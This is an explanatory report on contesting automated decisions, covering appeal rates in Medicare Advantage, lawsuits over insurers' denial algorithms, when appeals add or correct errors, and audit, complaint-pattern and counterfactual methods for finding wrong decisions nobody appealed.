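Joan phoned the agency because its letter listed a wage she had never earned. Many people who receive an adverse decision never challenge it. In Myers West's survey of social media users, 230 people had appealed a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. According to *Designing for Contestation*, some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal, and others thought nobody would reply.

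People who know how to appeal still have to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Even when there is no fee, appealing takes time, causes worry and costs money. Suppose a claimant could recover £500 but would lose £60 in wages and bus fares by appealing (invented figures). If she thinks her chance of winning is 10%, the appeal looks worth only £50 to her, less than the £60 she would lose, so she doesn't appeal. Nobody has told her the real chance, which may be 80%.

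Fear of retaliation also discourages appeals. A warehouse worker who disputes an automated productivity score will still need shifts from the same manager next week, and a benefit claimant may worry that a complaint will lead the agency to review the rest of her file. This fear probably stops the people who depend most on the deployer from appealing. A deployer can lower the risk of retaliation by hiding appeals from the managers who allocate work and excluding appeals from the data its software uses.

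### Denials in Medicare Advantage

The best figures on how often people appeal come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning they must approve a treatment before they agree to pay for it. If an insurer refuses, the patient or their doctor can appeal. Some insurers use software in these decisions, but the published totals don't separate automated denials from others.

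*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, has the latest figures for all insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 2025, but only for the six largest insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers one type of request.

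| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests to all insurers, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Standard (non-urgent) requests to the six largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Insurers don't have to publish this | 67% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The first two rows have different bases, so they don't show that denials rose or that appeals became harder to win between 2024 and 2025. In the first row, a partial denial counts as a denial and a partial win counts as a win.

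In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials and won about 380,000 of the appeals. Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million or so. If the same share of those would have been overturned on appeal, about 2.9 million were wrong. The true number is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A successful appeal may also mean that the first request lacked a document, in which case the insurer had reason to refuse it at the time.

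Success rates on appeal vary by treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. On appeal, they reversed only 36% and 43% of these denials, respectively, according to the American Hospital Association. A deployer therefore can't apply the success rate from one kind of case to another.

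People don't necessarily appeal most where they have the best chance. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, KFF found that 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport led to an appeal in 2022, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For medical equipment such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, only 1.5% of denials led to an appeal, and 63.9% of those succeeded. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment, but the low appeal rate still doesn't show that the decisions were sound.

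### Lawsuits over insurers' algorithms

UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, three of the largest US insurers, face proposed class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the program estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, aged 91, who had broken his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

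The 90% error rate that online posts often attribute to nH Predict is, as Potter points out, an allegation based on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Treating it as the tool's error rate is the same mistake as treating the 59% overturn rate at Appeals Centre Europe as the platforms' error rate. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. HHS OIG found a rate ninety times higher for nursing-facility admissions, but Lokken's dispute was about how long he could stay, and patients may appeal less often at that point. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth admission denials that people appealed. This reflects badly on naviHealth's first reviews, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of nH Predict, which estimates the length of care.

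UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the company, calls it a guide to the help a patient may need. The court hasn't settled this. It dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

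The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and underlying data. The order also cites a Senate report finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. Lokken's family could not have obtained this material through an ordinary appeal.

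Humana used the same program. A judge let claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract against it go ahead in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The case against Cigna concerns PxDx, which allegedly let doctors sign off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. The plaintiffs argue in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that Cigna knew only about 0.2% of patients would appeal a denial, and relied on the rest to pay the bill themselves or go without treatment. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a judge allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to assess whether care was necessary.

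None of these rulings establishes that an algorithm wrongly denied anyone care. Plaintiffs may struggle to prove it because some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claims, as Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes. UnitedHealth has published a review of its medical policies, but the review covered how the company writes the policies but not how staff apply them, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

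The lawsuits are also slow. The UnitedHealth case won't be ready for trial until about 6 December 2027, four years after it began, under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the Humana plaintiffs until April 2027 to finish arguing that they may represent a class. Patients who need rehabilitation now will have to use the ordinary appeal.

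### Do better-off people appeal more?

*When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay in the philosophy and psychology magazine Psyche, argues that individual appeals favour people with money and education. Its example is from 2020, when exam boards cancelled exams because of the pandemic and estimated students' grades. If the estimates favoured wealthy schools, appeals would have increased that advantage, because wealthy families would be better at getting low grades raised, while the inflated grades at their schools would stand.

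This is plausible, but the essay has no data on who appeals. The Medicare Advantage figures can't test it either, because insurers report totals for each contract, not the income or education of the people who appeal.

A deployer can check whether some groups appeal less often than others by dividing appeals by adverse decisions for each group, using postcode or preferred language if it doesn't know people's incomes. In an invented example, an agency wrongly refuses 500 richer and 500 poorer claimants. 20% of the richer group and 5% of the poorer group appeal, and 80% of the appeals in each group succeed, so the agency corrects 80 errors in the richer group and 20 in the poorer one. Its software wrongly refused the same number of people in each group, but after appeals 420 richer and 480 poorer people still have a wrong decision.

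### When appeals add errors

The essay also argues that appeals can increase the total number of errors when people with weak cases appeal confidently and reviewers give in to them.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly (the figures are invented). One person in ten appeals, whether or not the refusal was wrong, so the agency receives 100 appeals against wrong refusals and 900 against correct ones. Reviewers grant 80 of the 100, which corrects 80 errors, and 90 of the 900, which creates 90 new errors. The agency now has 1,000 − 80 + 90 = 1,010 wrong decisions.

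These reviewers are fairly good at their job, since they grant 80% of good appeals and only 10% of bad ones. But the agency made nine correct refusals for every wrong one, so out of every 100 appeals, the reviewers grant 8 good ones and 9 bad ones. The 17% overturn rate doesn't show that more than half of the reversals were mistakes.

In general, let $W$ be the number of wrong refusals and $R$ the number of correct ones. Let $a_W$ and $a_R$ be the shares of each that lead to an appeal, and $s_W$ and $s_R$ the shares of those appeals that succeed. Appeals increase the number of errors when

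$$R \, a_R \, s_R > W \, a_W \, s_W$$

The result depends on who appeals as well as on the reviewers:

| Change to the example | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 | 1,010 |
| 20% of wrongly refused people appeal | 160 | 90 | 930 |
| 5% of wrongly refused people and 15% of the others appeal | 40 | 135 | 1,095 |
| Reviewers grant only 5% of bad appeals | 80 | 45 | 965 |
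| 30% of both groups appeal | 240 | 270 | 1,030 |

The argument is much weaker when the original system is inaccurate. Psyche describes MiDAS, software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false. At that error rate, even a reviewer who believed everyone who appealed would have reduced the number of errors, unless guilty people had appealed more than five times as often as innocent ones.

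The essay also cites research, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, which found that adding human judgment to a statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. An appeal can differ because it brings in new information, as a phone call to the bakery would in Joan's case.

### When a wrongful refusal costs more

Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal costs $C_r$ and a wrongful grant costs $C_g$, appeals increase total harm only when

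$$R \, a_R \, s_R \, C_g > W \, a_W \, s_W \, C_r$$

In the original example, this means $90C_g > 80C_r$. Appeals therefore reduce harm when a wrongful refusal costs over 12.5% more than a wrongful grant. Suppose a wrongful grant costs the agency £500, and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant £800, including late rent and bank charges. Without appeals, the 1,000 errors cost £800,000. With appeals, 920 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful grants cost £781,000. The agency makes ten more errors but does £19,000 less harm. Reviewing the 1,000 appeals would cancel that gain if each review cost more than £19.

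Wrongly refusing someone a benefit or medical treatment will often be much worse than wrongly granting it. The opposite may be true of a licence to drive a lorry. If reviewers give in to a confident applicant with poor eyesight, other people may die, so appeals over these licences should require new medical evidence.

Psyche concludes that people should have a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced by mandatory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. Audits cover people who never complain. But if an audit finds that 10% of refusals were wrong, Joan still gets no money for her rent unless somebody reopens her case, so a deployer needs both audits and a way to reopen individual cases.

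### What job seekers value

People may want an appeal even if it corrects few errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options whose features vary at random. Each of 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in who made the decision and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out) or an independent bias audit.

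| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI suggestions or after AI screening | 27.2 |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value people placed on an appeal changed by less than three percentage points between system error rates of 10% and 30%. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, appeals should have mattered more in systems that made more of them, so people seem to value them for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues conclude that a more accurate system doesn't make up for taking away the right to appeal.

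The experiment can't show why. Participants may see an appeal as a sign of respect, or they may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes. The choices were hypothetical, the participants weren't a representative sample, and appealing took no time or effort. Real applicants might value an appeal less if they had to fill in a form.

Earlier research had suggested that people care about more than the result. Wang and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Folger in which having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. In 1990, Lind and colleagues found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. Later studies of software had similar findings. A 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its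 forecasts, even slightly. In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

Most of these studies kept the system's accuracy fixed or presented participants with decisions that affected somebody else. The 2026 experiment varied accuracy and procedure separately, and its participants were people whom such systems judge. In it, 7.8% of participants doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that use it. An employer therefore can't infer from a large number of applications, or from a lack of appeals, that applicants accept its methods.

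### Helping people with good cases

A one-step appeal makes it easier to complain. The decision letter could include a link or a prepaid card saying "this is wrong", and the deployer would open a review using the file it already holds. The letter could also give the success rate of similar appeals, so that people don't underestimate their chances. But an easier form attracts weak appeals as well as strong ones. In the table of invented figures, tripling both kinds increases the total to 1,030 errors. If reviewers grant only 5% of weak appeals, the same increase cuts the total to 895. A deployer should therefore improve its reviews before it advertises them.

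When review is automatic, people don't need the confidence to ask for it. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without further action by the patient. Medicaid plans run by private insurers and plans on the federal insurance marketplace lack this automatic step. In KFF's 2025 figures, the Medicaid plans reversed 47% of appealed denials and the marketplace plans reversed 43%, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at their denials. It may also lead them to grant some weak appeals to avoid that review, and the three markets differ in other ways that could explain some of the gap.

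The patient still has to make the first appeal. When a refusal could leave someone without a home, income or urgent treatment, the deployer should start the review itself. If the invented agency sent all 10,000 refusals to its reviewers, they would correct 800 wrongful refusals but add 900 wrongful grants, raising total errors from 1,000 to 1,100. Yet if a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful grant, total harm would fall by 35%. Automatic review is therefore worth the money for high-stakes refusals, but not for those that do little harm.

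Paid advocates can help people who don't understand the decision or are too ill to contest it. They can also advise against hopeless appeals. In Medicare Advantage, doctors can partly fill this role because they know the patient's case and can appeal on the patient's behalf. Paying advocates per appeal rewards them for filing weak cases, while paying them a share of the winnings leads them to ignore people who have lost small sums, such as £50. A salary from a fund that the deployer doesn't control avoids both problems.

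AI can turn a claimant's rough account into a clear letter, translate it and list the documents to attach. This would be most useful to people who write badly or don't speak the deployer's language. It can't supply facts that only the deployer holds, and it may invent facts. It also makes weak cases sound more persuasive, so reviewers should check the evidence and ignore how well the appeal is written. If Joan's agency already accepts "I have never worked at a bakery" over the phone, she gains little from having AI write a letter.

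Group complaints spread the cost and make it harder to retaliate against one person. The French Uber drivers, for example, complained through a human rights organisation. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 disputes over AI systems. Individuals usually acted after a system had harmed them. Public-interest groups also took up harms too diffuse for one person to prove, and unions and professional bodies sometimes objected before any harm occurred. Because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, their study can't show how often group complaints succeed.

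Organisations often responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm or delaying. UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases, and only then to allow wider disclosure. The court refused, partly because the individual and group questions were too closely connected. Even when complainants won, the results were often partial or reversible, so Pi and colleagues advise groups to keep up the pressure until the organisation has made the change. A group also has to find its members, many of whom won't know that software played any part in their refusal.

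## Finding wrong decisions that nobody appealed

A deployer has a list of everyone it has refused, so it can look for mistakes among people who don't know they have grounds to complain. It can do this in four main ways, which support different conclusions.

| Method | What it needs | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Random cases and careful re-examination | Roughly how many decisions are wrong | Which decisions outside the sample are wrong |
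| Count of successful appeals | Complete records of decisions and reversals | That at least a certain number of decisions were wrong | Errors that nobody appealed |
| Complaint patterns | Each group's share of complaints and of all the people affected | That a group suffers more harm than average, if it isn't much readier to complain | Harm that falls equally on everyone, and groups that stay silent |
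| Altered traits | The ability to run the software again | That a trait such as sex changed a particular decision | Errors unrelated to the traits, and bias through other data |

### Audit samples

Suppose Joan's agency refused or stopped 50,000 claims last year (all figures about the agency in this section are invented). It picks 1,000 of them at random, has experienced staff re-examine each one, and finds that 80 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%. Another random 1,000 would have given a slightly different answer, so the agency should also report a range. For a share $\hat{p}$ found in a random sample of $n$ cases, the usual 95% interval is

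$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The estimated error rate is 0.08 ± 0.017, or about 6.3% to 9.7%. The agency probably made between 3,200 and 4,800 wrong decisions, although it has identified only 80 of them.

The cases have to be chosen at random. If staff choose them, or skip those with missing files, the formula no longer applies. A missing file should count as a separate finding, since the agency can't show that the decision was right. The sample also has to come from the right list. Sampling refusals won't uncover wrongful grants, and no sample of decisions will include the Florida relatives who couldn't get past the online form.

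A sample that is large enough overall may be too small for a particular group. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases involve carers and 8 of those are wrong, the estimated error rate for carers is 16%, give or take 10 percentage points. The agency can sample more carers, but it then has to weight the results. Say carers receive 2,000 of the 50,000 decisions, and the agency examines 500 carers' cases and 500 others. If it finds errors in 16% of the carers' cases and 7% of the others, the overall error rate is (2,000 × 0.16 + 48,000 × 0.07)/50,000, or about 7.4%. The unweighted average of 11.5% would be much too high.

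The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong decisions that auditors miss. The agency can measure how often they miss them by planting known errors among the cases they review. If auditors catch 80% of wrong decisions and mark 1% of correct ones as wrong, a true error rate of $p$ will produce a measured rate of $0.80p + 0.01(1-p)$. A measured rate of 8% then implies a true rate of about 8.9%.

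The US government audits refused unemployment claims in every state. According to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a National Employment Law Project guide to the results, each state's annual sample should include at least 150 refusals of each of three types. The table shows the national results for 2023.

| Reason for refusal | Cases re-examined | Wrongly refused | Share of wrong refusals that the state had already resolved |
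|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past pay or work | 7,469 | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| The way the job ended | 7,719 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other reasons, such as not looking for work | 7,726 | 12.9% | 10.5% |

If these rates held for all refusals of each type, about 160,000 refusals in the first row and 430,000 in the last would have been wrong. Not all of these claimants were owed money, because some were ineligible for another reason or hadn't claimed for the weeks in question. Still, the states had found and resolved very few of the errors themselves.

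The auditors read the case file and also conduct new interviews and collect new data. The new evidence matters because in 45% of the wrong refusals over past pay, the state agency's normal procedures could not have detected the error. For instance, if an employer reported too little pay, the file would still look consistent. An auditor who read only Joan's file would see an income of £1,600 and a limit of £1,200, and would mark the decision as correct.

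Audits should count faulty procedure separately from wrong outcomes. In California, 97% of refusals based on past pay contained an error, but only 26% were wrongful refusals. In nearly three-quarters of the errors, the state mishandled a second period of earnings that could have qualified the person, but the person turned out not to qualify anyway. Reporting only the 97% would greatly overstate how many claimants lost money, while reporting only the 26% would hide that the state was skipping a step the law required.

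State samples are small, so their results are imprecise. In a specimen report for a made-up state, the U.S. Department of Labor gives a wrongful refusal rate of 11.55% from 128 cases, plus or minus 5.95 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Another line gives 0.76% plus or minus 1.48 points, which is what one error in 131 cases would produce. The usual formula is unreliable when errors are this rare, and here it gives a range that extends below zero. An exact calculation puts the upper limit at about 4%, so finding one error in a sample this size doesn't establish 99% accuracy.

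### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit doesn't necessarily improve decisions, even when it picks cases at random and staff correct the errors they find. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disability. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

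Because drafts were selected at random for this extra check, researchers could treat the programme as an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed further or how often their appeals succeeded. Most successful appeals end in a remand, where the court sends the case back to the Board to decide again.

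The Board nevertheless told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the Board got this figure by counting errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them. That share probably overstates the error rate for all the decisions the team passed, since veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A remand can also mean that the Board's judge explained the decision badly, not that the veteran should have won. But if the team had applied anything like the court's standard, it would have caught many of these cases.

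Ho and colleagues concluded that the programme probably failed by design. The Board was measuring its own accuracy, and every error the team reported lowered its accuracy figure. David Ames, one of the researchers, who had run the review office, told Stanford News that some of the Board's best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

The study shows that this check didn't reduce remands in the cases it covered, but it can't rule out a wider effect. Judges knew that the team might pick any draft, so they may have taken more care with all of them. A large effect of that kind is hard to believe, though, because the court kept sending back so many decisions. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the court had remanded about 80% of appealed decisions over the previous three fiscal years. The Board had no written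 procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and had lost some of the data, so GAO couldn't verify the rate for two of the four years it examined.

A deployer can avoid the Board's mistake by having its auditors report to someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on the result. The auditors should apply the same standard an outside tribunal would. When someone appeals a decision that the auditors have already passed, the deployer should compare the auditors' verdict with the result of the appeal, because that comparison revealed the problem at the Board.

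### A minimum from successful appeals

Appeals can't show how many decisions are wrong, but they can show a minimum number. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, November 2026), a paper by three Meta employees, works out what this implies for platforms that remove posts automatically.

Suppose a platform removes $D$ posts, of which $F$ were wrong under its own policy. Nobody knows $F$, but the platform knows $R$, the number of removals it reversed on appeal. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the reversed removals are some of the wrong ones, so $F$ is at least $R$. Some reversals may be unwarranted, for instance because the reviewer restored a post as a goodwill gesture. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of reversals that were unwarranted. The remaining $(1-\varepsilon)R$ corrected real mistakes, and therefore

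$$F \geq (1-\varepsilon)R$$

In the paper's example, a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, a limit called its error budget. It removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If a share $\varepsilon$ of those reversals were unwarranted, then at least $(1-\varepsilon) \times 4.7\%$ of the removals were wrong. This exceeds 3% unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 1 − 0.03/0.047, or about 36.2%. To argue that it had kept its promise, the platform would have to claim that more than a third of its reversals were unwarranted.

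The minimum holds regardless of who appeals. If only confident people appeal, $R$ will be smaller, but who complained about a removal doesn't change whether it was wrong. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal to find out that it has broken its promise. If all the reversals are warranted, it has broken the promise by the 30,001st, when about 64% of the eventual 47,000 reversals have come in.

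The argument relies on several assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the $D$ removals. A platform that sets this month's reversals against this month's removals will include reversals of older decisions.
- No removal counts twice.
- The appeal reviewer applied the same policy to the same evidence, without being more lenient.
- The true value of $\varepsilon$ is no higher than the value the platform assumes.
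- The platform set its error budget for this batch of decisions in advance, and independently of its appeals.

The assumption about evidence is awkward for a benefits agency. Joan's reviewer phoned the bakery and based her decision on evidence that the clerk never had, so Agarwal and colleagues would exclude the case. An agency could adapt the method by defining a wrong decision as one that conflicts with what was true when it was made. The call to the bakery would then count because it revealed what was already true in April, but a new job that Joan took in May wouldn't.

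American health insurance gives an idea of how far the minimum can fall below the true number of wrong decisions. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests to approve treatment and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). If all the reversals were warranted, at least 5.7% of the refusals were wrong. The inspector general also had outside experts re-examine a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. From that sample, it estimated that 13% of refused requests should have been approved under Medicare's rules.

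About 75% of appeals succeeded in 2014–2016, and using that as the error rate would have given an estimate nearly six times too high. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and groups of insurers.

A platform can have few reversals even when many of its decisions were wrong. If people can appeal only 2% of its removals, reversals can never exceed a 3% error limit, even if every removal was wrong. Reversals will also be low if the software and the appeal reviewers misapply the policy in the same way, or if the platform grants fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a low count as "no contradiction detected", or as uninformative if it could never have reached the limit.

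They also warn against trying to detect falling quality by comparing the number of reversals with an audit's upper limit on wrong removals. If the software gets worse and the audit records this correctly, the limit rises along with the reversals, and the two never conflict. A conflict points to a measurement error instead. If an audit puts wrong removals at no more than 20,000 but the platform has reversed 47,000, the platform should find out what was measured badly.

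The same reasoning applies to posts that a platform wrongly leaves up. If it later correctly removes 140,000 posts because users reported them, its software missed at least that many. Even if all one million of its automatic removals were right, the software caught at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, of the posts that broke the rules. This limit holds only if the million includes every way the platform removes such posts.

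The paper is theoretical and reports no trial, so nobody knows how often there would be enough reversals to exceed a realistic error budget. Outsiders would also struggle to run the check. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy, but it doesn't define accuracy or require a target in advance. A platform may even define accuracy as the share of decisions that it didn't overturn, and because that figure is calculated from the results of appeals, those results can't be used to test it.

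### Patterns in complaints

Complaints can also reveal that a system harms one group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares a group's share of the complaints, $\mu_G$, with its share of all the people affected, $\mu_G^0$. The deployer chooses a factor $\beta$, and the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that $\mu_G$ is more than $\beta$ times $\mu_G^0$.

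A group may complain more because the system harms it more, or because its members are readier to complain. To separate the two, let $\rho$ be the number of complaints per harmed person in the whole population, and $\rho_G$ the same ratio within the group. Let $RR_G$, the relative risk, be the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. A group's complaint rate is its rate of harm multiplied by its complaints per harmed person, so compared with the average,

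$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = RR_G \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

The left-hand side is at least $\beta$ if the alarm is right. If the deployer can also assume that $\rho_G$ is no more than $b$ times $\rho$, it follows that

$$RR_G \geq \frac{\beta}{b}$$

Suppose carers make up 10% of the agency's claimants and the test shows that they file at least 17.5% of the complaints, so $\beta$ is 1.75. If they file at most 25% more complaints per harmed person than average, $b$ is 1.25 and the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means the agency harms carers at least 40% more often than it harms the average claimant. If $b$ could be as high as 1.75, the complaints would not show that the agency harms carers more often than average.

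An audit sample can help the agency estimate $b$, which it would otherwise have to guess because complaints alone aren't enough to determine it. The audit identifies people who received a wrong decision whether or not they complained, so the agency can check how many of them complained in each group. The test also can't detect harm to a group that rarely complains, which may include the people most afraid of the deployer.

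The agency will want to check the complaints as they arrive instead of waiting for the end of the year. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every complaint will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. One version of the test Dai and colleagues use solves this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. The agency starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that carers file more than 17.5% of complaints. With a moderate stake, each complaint from a carer multiplies its money by 1.4125, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9125. If carers really file 17.5%, the average multiplier is 0.175 × 1.4125 + 0.825 × 0.9125 = 1, so the agency can't expect to make a profit. The chance that its money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often it checks.

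If the agency runs the test for 20 groups at once, it can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the threshold to £400. If carers in fact file 30% of complaints, the money will typically reach £400 after about 150 complaints. The real test also adjusts the stake as complaints come in.

Dai and colleagues ran it on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports from the US vaccine safety database in the order they had arrived. With $\beta$ set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Research confirmed only later that young men were the worst affected group. However, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, while an official in early 2021 would have had to choose it from many, perhaps with the help of early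 case studies.

Their other test combined real American mortgage applications from 2019 with simulated complaints. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They simulated three patterns of complaining among about 183,000 refused applicants, and ran the betting test 100 times for each. The table gives the average number of complaints before the first alarm, and how often the flagged group had really suffered harm compared with the average.

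| Who complains | Complaints needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Complaints needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had suffered more harm than average even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. The mathematics didn't guarantee this, because under that pattern one group filed 2.7 times as many complaints per harmed person as average. An alarm at 1.8 therefore proves only that the relative risk is at least 1.8/2.7, or 0.67. A faster version of the test did go wrong under the same pattern, flagging groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05 when $\beta$ was set at 1.6.

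A higher threshold also requires far more complaints. At 1.8, the betting test needed over 16,000 under the most favourable pattern, and in one of the 100 runs it hadn't raised an alarm after 40,000. A deployer should therefore start with a low $\beta$ and raise it as complaints accumulate, which the method allows. The deployer can use an alarm to decide where to draw its next audit sample, but an alarm doesn't show which members of the group received a wrong decision, or even that any particular refusal was wrong, since a lender may have had other reasons.

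### Changing a trait and running the decision again

A deployer can test individual decisions directly for some kinds of discrimination. Stewart would let a rejected engineer change her graduation year and see whether her score rose. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a test like this that a deployer can run for every applicant, without waiting for anyone to ask.

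The audit runs the software twice for each applicant. The second time, it gives the applicant the favoured group's values for protected traits such as sex, race and age, and for known proxies, meaning data that stand in for a trait as graduation year does for age. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x')$ the new one, the effect of the traits is

$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x')$$

The audit flags a decision if the change moves the score across the pass mark. In one of Barach's examples, an applicant failed with a score of 28.1, but changing her sex, age group and race raised her score to 66.3, which was a pass.

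This is strong evidence that the traits affected her result, because the same software gave both scores. The audit attributes 9.8 points of the difference to her sex, 7.2 to her age and 4.5 to her race, a total of 21.5 of the 38 points. This breakdown comes from a simplified model of the software, so a reviewer should rely on the two scores and treat the breakdown as a rough guide.

Without any hiring records, Barach used COMPAS data on defendants and American census data, in which he treated an income above $50,000 as success in a job application. He also trained the scoring models himself and gave them the protected traits as inputs, which an employer's software may not receive.

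In the census data, 0.9% of the 14,653 decisions tested were rejections that would have been acceptances without the effect of the traits. Barach ranked all the decisions by the size of $\Delta$ and counted how many of these harmed applicants a reviewer would find by working down the list. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when the reviewer picked people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group. Finding 80% required reviewing 34% of the decisions.

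Barach's definition of a harmed applicant comes from the same calculation as these figures. An employer that has run every decision twice can list the rejections that became acceptances, and it will have found all the harmed applicants after reviewing 0.9% of the decisions. The recall figures therefore show how well the size of $\Delta$ ranks decisions, but not whether the audit finds discrimination that a court or an independent investigator has established.

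About 7% of the census decisions changed from acceptance to rejection, which also seems inconsistent with the method as described, because everyone was supposed to receive the favoured group's values. The calculation may have used a different baseline.

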